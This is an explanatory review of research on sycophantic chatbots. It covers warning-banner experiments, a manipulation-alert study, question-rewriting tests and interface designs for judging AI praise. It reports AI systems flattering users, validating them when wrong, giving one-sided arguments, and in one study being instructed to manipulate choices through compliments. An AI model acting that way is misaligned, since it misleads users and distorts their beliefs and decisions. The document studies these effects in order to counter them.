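The simulated user who knew that her chatbot might be sycophantic was much less likely to become certain of a falsehood than the one who trusted it. In 2026, researchers tested whether giving real users the same information in a warning banner helps. Explicit warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the AI but had little or no detectable effect on what they believed after talking to it.

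### Three banners above a chat

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants first read descriptions of ambiguous disputes, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and continued only if something very similar had happened to them. They then had an eight-round conversation with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and to suggest a step, such as an apology, only if the participant asked about it.

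The groups differed only in the banner that stayed above the chat. One group had no banner. Another saw the notice "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a sycophancy warning, which said the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last group saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain notice made no detectable difference to any rating. Most participants probably already knew that they were talking to an AI. Even when the information is new, it may not help much. In an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, knowing that a reply came from an AI lowered people's trust in the reply but not its influence on them.

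Both sycophancy warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Moral trust (roughly, trust in its honesty and good intentions) fell the most, by 0.18 standard deviations with the short warning and 0.16 with the longer one. Trust in its performance and ratings of its objectivity each fell by 0.11 with either warning. Willingness to use it again fell by 0.15 with the short warning and 0.11 with the longer one. These effects are small. Even with the largest, a randomly chosen person who saw the short warning would have less moral trust in the chatbot than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner only about 55% of the time.

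The researchers measured influence by asking participants how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. They set 0.15 standard deviations in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. They would conclude that a banner gave no meaningful protection only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below a benefit of that size. In the table, protection means a lower rating for being in the right and a higher one for willingness to repair the conflict.

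| Outcome and banner | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | Largest protective effect in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right: plain AI notice | −0.05 | −0.15 to +0.06 | 0.15 |
| In the right: sycophancy warning | −0.08 | −0.19 to +0.03 | 0.19 |
| In the right: warning plus harms | −0.09 | −0.20 to +0.02 | 0.20 |
| Repair: plain AI notice | +0.03 | −0.08 to +0.14 | 0.14 |
| Repair: sycophancy warning | +0.06 | −0.05 to +0.17 | 0.17 |
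| Repair: warning plus harms | −0.01 | −0.12 to +0.09 | 0.09 |

No banner had a statistically significant effect on either outcome. But only two of the six results clearly meet the researchers' standard for "no meaningful protection", and a third is borderline. The other three are inconclusive, including both results for the short sycophancy warning. With about 650 people in each group, the experiment would have missed a true effect of 0.08 roughly 70% of the time.

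The longer warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's sense of being in the right by 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size, so the results also don't establish that the warnings changed every perception more than they changed beliefs. The contrast is much clearer between moral trust, which the longer warning lowered by 0.16, and willingness to repair the conflict, which it barely changed.

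Every participant talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so nobody can calculate from this experiment what share of the chatbot's influence a warning removed. The earlier live conversations give a rough idea of how large that influence is. In those, Cheng and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic chatbot and users of a critical one differed by 1.03 points on being in the right and 0.49 points on willingness to repair the conflict. Judging from the confidence intervals, those differences are about 0.63 and 0.26 standard deviations.

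On that scale, lowering people's sense of being in the right by 0.09 would undo about a seventh of the effect, and lowering it by 0.20 about a third. For repairing the conflict, the smallest change the researchers had decided would matter was 0.15, which is more than half of the effect, so a warning could undo half the damage and still fall short. These shares are probably too low, because some of the original difference came from the critical chatbot telling people they were wrong.

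The warnings did not noticeably backfire either. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that labels could give users a false sense of protection, and a user might relax on seeing that a company has been open about the problem. But the intervals suggest that the warnings made people at most very slightly surer that they had been in the right.

### Showing users an AI that takes both sides

Users who read a banner have to take it on trust that an AI agrees with people who are wrong. A short video could show them this happening, for example with one AI supporting both people in the same quarrel. Viewers would then have evidence that its support does not depend on who is asking. Children in the tracing experiment had similar evidence when they saw a teacher praise good and bad tracings alike.

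Even one such demonstration should matter to an ideal learner. Suppose an author thinks an AI is equally likely to be the selective reviewer or the sycophant from the earlier example. If the author sees it praise one good draft and one weak one, the chance that it is the sycophant rises from 50% to about 84%. If a new draft has a 30% chance of being good, a compliment from the AI should then raise that chance to 34%. Without the demonstration, the compliment would have raised it to 42%, so the demonstration should reduce the compliment's effect by about two thirds.

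But adults watching such a video would have a harder task than the children did. The bad tracings were plainly bad, but in a quarrel both people may have a point, so a viewer could think an AI that supports each of them is just being tactful. Viewers would also have to apply the lesson when an AI supports their own side.

### Sycophancy blindness

People often fail to notice bias in an AI that agrees with them. Rathje and colleagues described this "blindness to sycophantic AI" in a 2025 study, covered in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Most of the novice programmers Bo and colleagues studied also failed to notice the bias.

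People seem able to recognise flattery when they see it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read about conflicts at work and in private life, each followed by an AI's reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written replies at five levels of validation, including one that glorified the user's side. Participants recognised the excessive validation and trusted it less. However, the conflicts were invented, and the replies were designed to differ in how much they validated the user. Someone discussing their own quarrel with an AI has no more moderate reply to compare with the flattering one, which may simply seem correct.

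Users may not notice how much an AI has changed their opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied spoken conversations in which an AI either argued for a position or took no side, and was sycophantic with some participants but not others. Sycophancy made people feel the AI's views were closer to their own, especially when the AI argued for a position. The researchers found differences in how much people's opinions changed, but no matching differences in how persuasive people thought the AI had been. If users misjudge an AI's influence on them, a warning can make them suspicious of the AI without prompting them to reconsider an opinion they think is their own.

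### Telling people and letting them be fooled

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that people need to experience an AI's failures because being told about them gives weaker protection. The argument draws on inoculation theory, which William McGuire developed in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. According to the theory, people resist an argument better after they have met a weakened form of it, realised that their own view is vulnerable and practised responding. Giving them more reasons for what they already believe helps less. Komissarov expects a student whom an AI has fooled to be more careful than one who has only been taught that "AI hallucinations exist".

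The approach has had some success against misinformation. Researchers ran 90-second videos as YouTube ads, showing about 5.4 million users weakened examples of emotional language, false choices and scapegoating. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content, and each view cost about five cents. In the game *Bad News*, players produced misleading content themselves, which built stronger resistance than only seeing examples.

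The YouTube result offers only limited encouragement about sycophancy. Viewers learned to recognise manipulation, and warnings already help people recognise sycophancy to some extent. Inoculation also normally protects an existing opinion from attack, while a sycophantic AI pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Someone who has practised defending an opinion may be more receptive to an AI that supplies new reasons for it.

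Komissarov proposes teaching learners a skill, because the aim here is not to protect existing opinions. For each AI output, learners decide whether to accept it, check it or take it to a human expert. In Komissarov's courses, students tended to accept AI output uncritically at first, grew frustrated after failures that had consequences for them, and ended up trusting the AI for some tasks but not others. These are a teacher's informal observations, with no comparison group, and Komissarov says the method has not been tested for AI.

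Marvel and Ju (2026) took up the idea in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, which, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, showed that warning labels do not reduce the overconfidence sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. This extends the disappointing results from personal conflicts to politics, but only for labels. A stronger test of Komissarov's idea would let people receive support for their own side of a quarrel, then show them the same AI supporting the other person. If they only watched a video of somebody else's conflict, they could still think their own case was different.

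### Why people can distrust an AI and still agree with it

One possible explanation is that warnings affect people's considered opinion of an AI, while its influence comes from making them feel understood and cared for. The banners had no detectable effect on those feelings. The shoppers in Chan and Sengupta's study also responded to compliments they had recognized as insincere. But feeling understood may be a pleasant side effect rather than the cause of the AI's influence. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic AI made users feel more understood than the neutral one did, but left them no more certain of their views.

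People may also accept the warning but think it applies to others, which psychologists call the third-person effect. The banners warn about a chatbot that agrees with you "even when you are wrong", so people who think they were right can assume the warning doesn't apply to them.

Such people are not necessarily reasoning badly. Someone who was 80% sure of being in the right before the conversation should still be 80% sure after hearing from an AI that supports everybody. The warning is a reason to ignore the AI's support, but it is not evidence that the person is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people only after the conversation how far they had been in the right, so they could not separate those whom the AI had persuaded from those who had been confident all along. People whose views the AI had not changed had nothing to correct, so including them would make a useful warning look less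 effective.

The word "may" is also too vague to show how often the AI supports people who are wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance they were in the right and expects the AI to support 95% of people who were. If it also supports 20% of people who were in the wrong, its support should raise their estimate to 83%. If it supports half of them, the estimate should rise to 66%, and if it supports 95% of them, the estimate should stay at 50%. The warning is consistent with all three rates. The chatbot in the experiment had instructions to side with every participant, so even someone who took the banner seriously could easily have discounted its support too little.

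Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning could make people feel they understand how the AI works, which might encourage them to rely on it. They cite research by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. This false sense of understanding could explain why some warnings fail, but it fits the banner experiment poorly, since participants who saw the sycophancy warnings trusted the chatbot less and were less willing to return to it.

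A better-supported explanation is that what the AI says about the issue persuades people, whatever they think of the AI. PsyPost reports that in the study by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation increased their enjoyment. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted a chatbot's effect on decisions much better than flattering language did. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* shows how true examples can make a user more confident without any compliments.

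In Cheng and colleagues' own experiments on personal conflicts, the sycophantic AI gave one-sided replies that were significantly less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. A banner saying that the chatbot tends to agree with its user does not supply the missing view. To correct for the omission, the user has to work out what the other person would have said, and many of Enke's participants forgot about missing information even when they knew the rule that had hidden it.

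Yet an argument's persuasiveness depends partly on its source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people in the United States spend three rounds discussing with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT changed their minds less if the researchers had first portrayed it as politically biased. So a warning can reduce an AI's influence as well as its reputation.

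The results may differ because of what people want to believe. In that experiment, the warning gave participants a reason to dismiss arguments against their opinion, while in the sycophancy experiments it gave them a reason to dismiss arguments for it. People who welcome an argument have less reason to look for its flaws, even if they distrust its source. This would explain both results, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm it. A direct test would keep the warning and the quality of the arguments the same, and vary only whether the AI agreed with the participant.

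Reducing an AI's influence is not always better. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants held false beliefs, so discounting ChatGPT made them less likely to correct those beliefs.

### Laws that rely on disclosure

Lawmakers have begun turning to disclosure, particularly to protect minors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, which would stop AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. They say recent proposals on social uses of AI focus on plainly stating that a chatbot is AI. In their experiment, the banner with this statement was the only one that changed neither people's opinion of the chatbot nor its influence on them.

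Lawmakers who want to protect users from sycophancy have little evidence that a plain notice that they are talking to an AI will do it. The experiment did not test how minors respond, and most of its participants were between 25 and 44. A law can have other reasons for requiring the notice. People may have a right to know whether they are talking to a machine, and some users of companion chatbots may be less clear about that than participants in a study of AI.

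Warnings have worked better against false news. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research by Martel and Rand showing that fact-checkers' labels are effective even for people who distrust fact-checkers. Each label applies to a particular claim that someone has checked, so it gives readers the result of that check as well as a warning. A sycophancy banner above a chat applies to deserved and undeserved support alike, and nobody has checked whether, for example, the user was right to leave a friend off a guest list.

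Sycophancy warnings could still protect people by making them return to a sycophantic chatbot less often. The chatbot would then influence them less over time, even if each conversation affected them as much as before. The evidence for this is that people who were warned said they were less likely to return, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, but nobody tracked whether they actually returned less often.

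## Interface designs that could help users judge AI praise

A warning banner tells users that a chatbot may flatter them, but not how much to discount a particular compliment. An interface could help them judge this by showing how the AI treats other people's work, or by changing the AI's input. Researchers have tested only a few such designs on people using a flattering AI.

| What the user needs | Design | Evidence so far |
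|---|---|---|
| To see that praise does not vary | Display of the AI's praise rate | Proposal only |
| | The AI's verdict on a known weak sample | Proposal only |
| | Alert when a reply flatters | Tested on sycophancy and four other kinds of manipulation |
| To learn how good the work is | Outcomes reported later | One small test on sycophancy, and a larger one registered |
| | Independent grade | Proposal only |
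| To get informative praise | Neutral tone | Tested on sycophancy, with no detectable protection |
| | Statements turned into questions | Tested on sycophantic replies, but not on users |
| | Hidden authorship | Tested mainly on a different AI bias |
| | Drafts ranked against each other | Tested only on other faults in AI scoring |
| | A required weakness | Built into a writing tool, effect on sycophancy unknown |
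| To protect their own judgement | Self-rating before the AI replies | Related designs tested on other AI errors, with mixed results |

### Showing how often the AI praises

Suppose an interface told authors that a chatbot had praised 87% of the drafts it saw last month. If about 30% of those drafts were good, that one figure limits what a compliment can mean. Of every 1,000 drafts, 300 are good and 870 receive praise. Even if all 300 good drafts are among the 870, only 300 ÷ 870, or 34%, of the praised drafts are good. In general,

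chance that a praised draft is good ≤ share of drafts that are good ÷ share of drafts that receive praise

An author whose drafts are typical should therefore raise their belief from 30% to 34% at most.

A better display would show how often the chatbot praises good drafts and how often it praises weak ones, based on drafts that editors had already judged. Suppose it praised 92 of 100 good drafts and 85 of 100 weak ones. The likelihood ratio is 92 ÷ 85, or 1.08, so a typical author who starts out 30% sure that a draft is good should be 32% sure if the chatbot praises it and 19% sure if it doesn't.

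A more confident author, who was 80% sure their work was good before the compliment, should be 81% sure after it. Someone who overrates their work could therefore understand the display perfectly and still overrate it.

The rates would have to match the user's subject and the current version of the model. They should probably also distinguish between kinds of praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models praised users' insight in 19.5% to 44.0% of replies, depending on the model, and did so excessively in 17.2% to 43.0%, so nearly all of this praise seems to have been excessive. The models praised achievement, such as getting an answer right, in 13.0% to 22.9% of replies, but excessively in only 4.2% to 5.0%.

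Someone would also have to measure the praise reliably. Vennemeyer and colleagues' scoring method ranks a reply that human judges considered excessive above one that they did not about 92% of the time. GPT-5.4 does so 70% of the time when asked to judge sycophancy directly. A company that asked a general-purpose model to count its own flattery could end up with a misleading display.

The interface could instead show how the AI rates a weak sample. Authors might dismiss its praise for a stranger's bad essay because they assume their own is obviously better. Praise for a copy of their own draft with the central argument removed would be harder to dismiss, and no expert would need to grade that copy. If the chatbot called both versions compelling, its praise could not have depended on the argument. Some Reddit users already test chatbots with deliberately bad ideas, but nobody appears to have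 tested whether an interface that did this for users would improve their judgement.

### An alert during the conversation

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a design that responds to individual replies. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten set points, the researchers instructed the chatbot to manipulate the user. Twice it complimented the user's taste or instincts and then made a suggestion. At the other eight points, it favoured a product, claimed to have human memories, slipped in a topic the user had not raised, or encouraged something harmful.

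A separate AI model checked each reply. In one group, a cartoon dog barked when this model detected manipulation, then named the suspected type and asked the user to reconsider the exchange. These users could dismiss the alert, and they followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% in a group without the dog. In a third group, users had to write a response to the dog before continuing. They followed 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either other group.

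People's hotel choices give the clearest evidence of a benefit. The chatbot promoted a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated than the alternative. Half of the people without the dog chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissible alerts.

The alert reduced the chatbot's influence without making people noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Users could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% of all participants flagged none of the manipulative ones. Warning banners lowered people's opinion of a sycophantic chatbot but did not detectably reduce its influence. The alert may work better because it appears just before a decision and is about a particular reply.

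The dog's value against flattery is less certain. Of the five kinds of manipulation, people followed suggestions most often after a compliment (77.0%), and they flagged only 4.0% of the compliments. But the suggestion may have been a good one, and the researchers didn't test it without the compliment. The dog also barked at about four of the 18 messages that were supposed to be harmless, and users may have become more suspicious of everything the chatbot suggested. With 30 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

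### Supplying the truth about the work

An interface could ask an author, months later, whether an editor accepted the chapter, and show the answer beside the chatbot's original verdict. This would build the track record that most users lack. In experiments with simple questions, feedback on outcomes helped people choose better advisers, and Carro found that trust in a sycophantic ChatGPT fell among users who saw the right answers. A writer who finishes one chapter a month would need years to collect enough outcomes, but pooling results from many users would be much faster.

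Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*) registered a larger experiment on how knowing the correct answer affects people's ratings of an AI. They planned to have 800 American adults answer 40 multiple-choice questions, either on maths and English usage or on political and social facts that people often get wrong. On 30 of the questions, participants would see an AI's answer, say how likely it was to be correct, and rate it out of five stars. Half the participants would learn the correct answer before rating the AI's answer, and half afterwards.

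The researchers also planned to vary how sycophantic the AI was while keeping its accuracy almost constant. In every group, the AI would agree with 75% of participants' correct answers, but it would agree with 45% of their wrong answers in the more sycophantic groups and 25% in the others. For a participant who gets 60% of the questions right, the AI would be right about 63% of the time in the more sycophantic groups and 64% in the others.

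Yet agreement from the more sycophantic version would be much weaker evidence. Its likelihood ratio would be 75 ÷ 45, or 1.7, compared with 75 ÷ 25, or 3, for the less sycophantic version. When the AI agreed, this participant should be 71% sure of being right with the more sycophantic version and 82% sure with the other. Comparing people's stated beliefs with figures like these would show whether they discount agreement by the right amount. Participants would also predict their score on the last ten questions, which could reveal whether the AI's agreement had made them overconfident.

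The timing of the ratings matters because people who rate AI replies for training usually aren't told the correct answer. If participants who know the correct answer give lower ratings to agreeable but wrong replies, companies could ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after the outcome is known instead of straight after the reply. The researchers planned to finish collecting data in May 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

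For work that has no outcome yet, an interface could supply an independent grade. Naveed and Fain used such grades to compare the emails people wrote with their four chatbots. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded each draft from 0 to 5 using the marking guide for TOEFL, a test of English. The grading was blind to which chatbot had helped and whether the draft was the first or final one. Participants never saw these grades, so the study could not show whether seeing them would have changed anyone's opinion of their email.

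A grader that doesn't know what the author hopes to hear can still be too generous to everybody. In *Before the Action* (2026), AI judges scored submissions in a test of how well AI models form hypotheses. In scientific subjects, 95% to 98% of the scores were at least 4 out of 5. If a judge gave scores that high to 96% of drafts, and 30% of all drafts were good, a high score could raise an author's confidence that a draft was good from 30% to at most 31%.

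### Changing what the AI sees and says

Removing compliments may not help much, because an interface that deleted words like "brilliant" would still leave the AI's one-sided arguments. The Decoder reports that Cheng and colleagues compared a warm, human-sounding style with a neutral, machine-like one in their research on personal conflicts. Style had no significant effect on how much people thought they were at fault or how willing they were to make amends, although it did affect their moral trust in the AI.

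There is stronger evidence for hiding the user's opinion from the AI. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether AI models are less sycophantic when users ask a question than when they make a statement. The researchers took 40 yes-or-no questions with no settled answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements for or against the same claim. Some were plain, while others began with words like "I believe" or "I am convinced".

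GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two AI graders scored every reply from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, and scores for statements were 24 percentage points higher. Beliefs drew more sycophancy than plain statements, and convictions drew the most. Most of the sycophancy was mild, with a median score of 1.

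Dubois and colleagues then tried turning statements into questions automatically. The table converts their estimates into odds, with answering the statement directly set to 1. A lower figure means less sycophancy.

| How the model handled a statement | Odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Answered it directly | 1 |
| Answered it after an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.54 |
| Turned it into a question, then answered | 0.38 |
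| Answered a question that another model had made from it | 0.19 |

The last method worked best, perhaps because the model that answered never saw the user's statement. But part of the improvement may come from how the graders measured sycophancy. A neutral question contains no opinion to agree with, so a reply could support the claim just as strongly and still be graded as less sycophantic. The study also had no human participants, so it cannot show that the rewritten questions helped users make better judgements. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what a user meant.

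Turning a statement into a question does not help if the message still includes the user's opinion. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and tested both options each time. On average, the models said yes to 48% of neutral questions like "Is Luna the better choice?" When the user first said "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by 24 percentage points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

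Small changes in wording also had large effects. When the user said that Luna was the better choice, models agreed 41% of the time if the user added "right?" and 68% of the time if the user added "maybe?" An interface could avoid this effect by naming both options and leaving out the user's preference. In Parikh's test, naming both options lowered agreement with a neutral question to 31%, though many of the "no" answers may have been refusals to choose.

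When an author asks a chatbot for feedback, it may assume that the author wrote the draft. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found more excessive praise when users added "What do you think?" An interface could instead present the draft as an anonymous submission. Sharma and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would help, because assistants gave warmer comments when users claimed to have written the text.

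The most direct test of disguising authorship concerns a different bias, AI judges' preference for their own writing. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing two words with synonyms made judges less likely to recognise their own answers, and less likely to prefer them when the other answer was better. The nearest evidence for human authors comes from Dubois and colleagues, who changed "I believe" to "the user believes". This reduced sycophancy slightly, but less than an instruction not to be sycophantic did.

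### Ranking drafts and requiring criticism

Ranking drafts can reveal differences that generous scores hide. In *Before the Action*, direct comparisons separated the submissions much more clearly than scores did. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that a judge gave identical scores to 67% of pairs of replies. When GPT-5 compared the two replies directly, it nearly always chose one, and its choices were considerably better than those implied by its separate scores. The paper warns that comparisons can amplify other biases in AI judges.

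Sometimes an AI's scores already put drafts in the right order. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), comparing papers lost its advantage over scoring them individually once the researchers recalibrated the scores. An interface could then tell an author that 70% of drafts score higher than their 8 out of 10. Drafts with identical scores would still need a direct comparison.

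A ranking of the author's own drafts would still not show whether any of them was good. The interface could fix this by mixing in drafts of known quality without identifying them to the AI. If the AI ranked the author's chapter below three that publishers had rejected, the author would be unlikely to take the result as praise. However, all of this evidence concerns AI judges, not how a ranking affects an author who hopes for a compliment.

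An interface could also require the AI to name a weakness. Writor, a writing feedback tool, does something similar. According to *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), its designers made praise specific and combined it with criticism to avoid sycophancy. Participants thought positive comments reinforced good habits, but they rated Writor's feedback lowest on specificity. The evaluation does not show whether the design reduced sycophancy.

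If the AI must name a weakness in every draft, the author learns nothing from the fact that it named one, just as they would learn nothing from indiscriminate praise. They can learn only from how serious the weakness is. But a chatbot could meet the requirement by suggesting a shorter title for a chapter whose argument fails, and the author might conclude that the chapter has no worse problem.

### Asking for the user's verdict first

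An author could rate a chapter before seeing the AI's rating. If the author gives it 5 out of 10, the AI gives it 9, and the author settles on 7, the author has moved halfway toward the AI's rating, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The interface could show that this weight should be close to 0 if the AI gives nearly everything a 9. The AI must not see the author's first rating, because it might just agree with it.

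Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before accepting an AI's answer. The best-known test of them is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that such designs reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations of its answers did. But people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

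Newer results are mixed. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Asking users what the plan assumed reduced overreliance the most, and did not make the task more mentally demanding. Adding a second exercise, which asked how the result would differ if a step changed, did not help further and may have been worse, though users thought the second exercise was more helpful. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit from requiring a written response. They also cite an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

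None of these experiments tested whether rating one's own work first protects against praise, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment all stated a leaning before they talked to a chatbot. On decisions without a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot still raised their certainty by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary one. But the chatbots usually knew the user's leaning, so the result might have been different if it had stayed private.

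The benefit would also depend on the author. Someone who rates their chapter a 5 has a record of their doubts when the AI calls it superb, but someone who rates it a 9 will see the AI agree and may become even more confident.

### The risk of discounting too much

A design that makes users suspicious can also make them ignore deserved praise. In the earlier example of two reviewers, suppose an author enters a draft in a competition only if it is more likely than not to be good. Entering a good draft earns $100 on average, and entering a weak one loses $100. The table gives the results for 1,000 drafts, of which 300 are good.

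| Reviewer | How the author treats praise | Good drafts entered | Weak drafts entered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophant | As if it were selective | 294 | 651 | −$35,700 |
| Sycophant | Correctly | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Selective | Correctly | 270 | 140 | +$13,000 |
| Selective | Ignores it | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Believing the sycophant costs more here, but ignoring the selective reviewer still costs $13,000. With lower entry fees or larger prizes, ignoring the selective reviewer could easily cost more than believing the sycophant.

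Real chatbots also provide information along with the flattery. On questions with correct answers, Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations in one analysis, and their more sycophantic one reduced them by 0.10. In another analysis, which allowed for differences between participants, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Users who dismissed everything from the ordinary chatbot would have lost a real benefit.

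Noshin and colleagues describe Reddit users who found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless once they saw that it would validate any position, and who no longer knew which of its answers to believe. A display with separate praise rates for each subject could help these users by showing where the praise was informative. A general alert, such as a barking dog, could make the problem worse if it often went off without good reason.

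### Users who prefer flattery

Users might switch off any of these designs or move to a chatbot without them, because participants in several experiments, including those by Cheng and colleagues, rated the more flattering chatbot higher. A company that displayed an honest praise rate might lose customers to one that did not.

This preference may be weaker than those experiments suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of people's choices between AI replies. In two of them, the preferred reply was only slightly more likely to contain inappropriate agreement, and in the third there was almost no difference. People liked agreement more when they were right. Users in Conlon and Schwardmann's study also got nothing they valued from extra flattery. Separate tools such as browser extensions could avoid the commercial problem, although people who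 enjoy the flattery are unlikely to install them.

Other users want comfort rather than an assessment. One Reddit user who claimed to be a mental health professional defended ChatGPT's affirming style. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic AI immediately provides emotional support. Showing a praise rate to someone who has just described a bereavement would be unkind and useless. Dubois and colleagues suggest allowing exceptions to their own method when people want reassurance.

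Raux and Zuo distinguish between verbal and numerical sycophancy. One compromise based on this distinction is that an AI could vary its encouragement by user while keeping its forecasts and verdicts accurate. LaMontagne explains that companies might give more encouragement to an unconfident new employee and less to an experienced manager. This would work only if users did not mistake the encouragement for an assessment.

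### Changing the model instead

Even a perfectly informed user cannot get information from the AI's praise that it does not contain. In the competition example, an author who learns to discount the sycophant avoids losing $35,700 but gains nothing from its praise. The author needs a more selective reviewer to gain the further $13,000. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, expecting flattery did not fully protect even a simulated ideal reasoner.

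Making the model less sycophantic also helps people who never read a warning or open a settings menu, and developers have made some progress. In *Selling Sycophancy*, Kerns describes Anthropic's analysis of a million conversations, which found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those in which people sought personal guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic used the results to train its next model, which was measurably less sycophantic about relationships. Dubois and colleagues also found much less sycophancy in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in the older GPT-4o.

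Parikh found that newer models in most families were less likely than older ones to agree with a user who ended a claim with "right?" But the models that resisted this phrase still tended to agree with users who said they had made up their minds. A developer who tested only the first phrasing could wrongly conclude that a model was no longer sycophantic.

Users will keep encountering flattering models, because companies differ in how much they reduce sycophancy and people can ask a chatbot to be more supportive. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.1% from GPT-5.4, but in 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Someone who uses several chatbots would need to discount each one's praise by a different amount.

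Partial improvement can make the user's task harder, because occasional flattery is harder to recognise than constant flattery. If a company replaced the sycophant in the competition example with the selective reviewer, an author who had learned to ignore its praise would miss out on the $13,000. A praise-rate display could alert this author to the change, because the share of drafts receiving praise would fall from about 95% to 41%.
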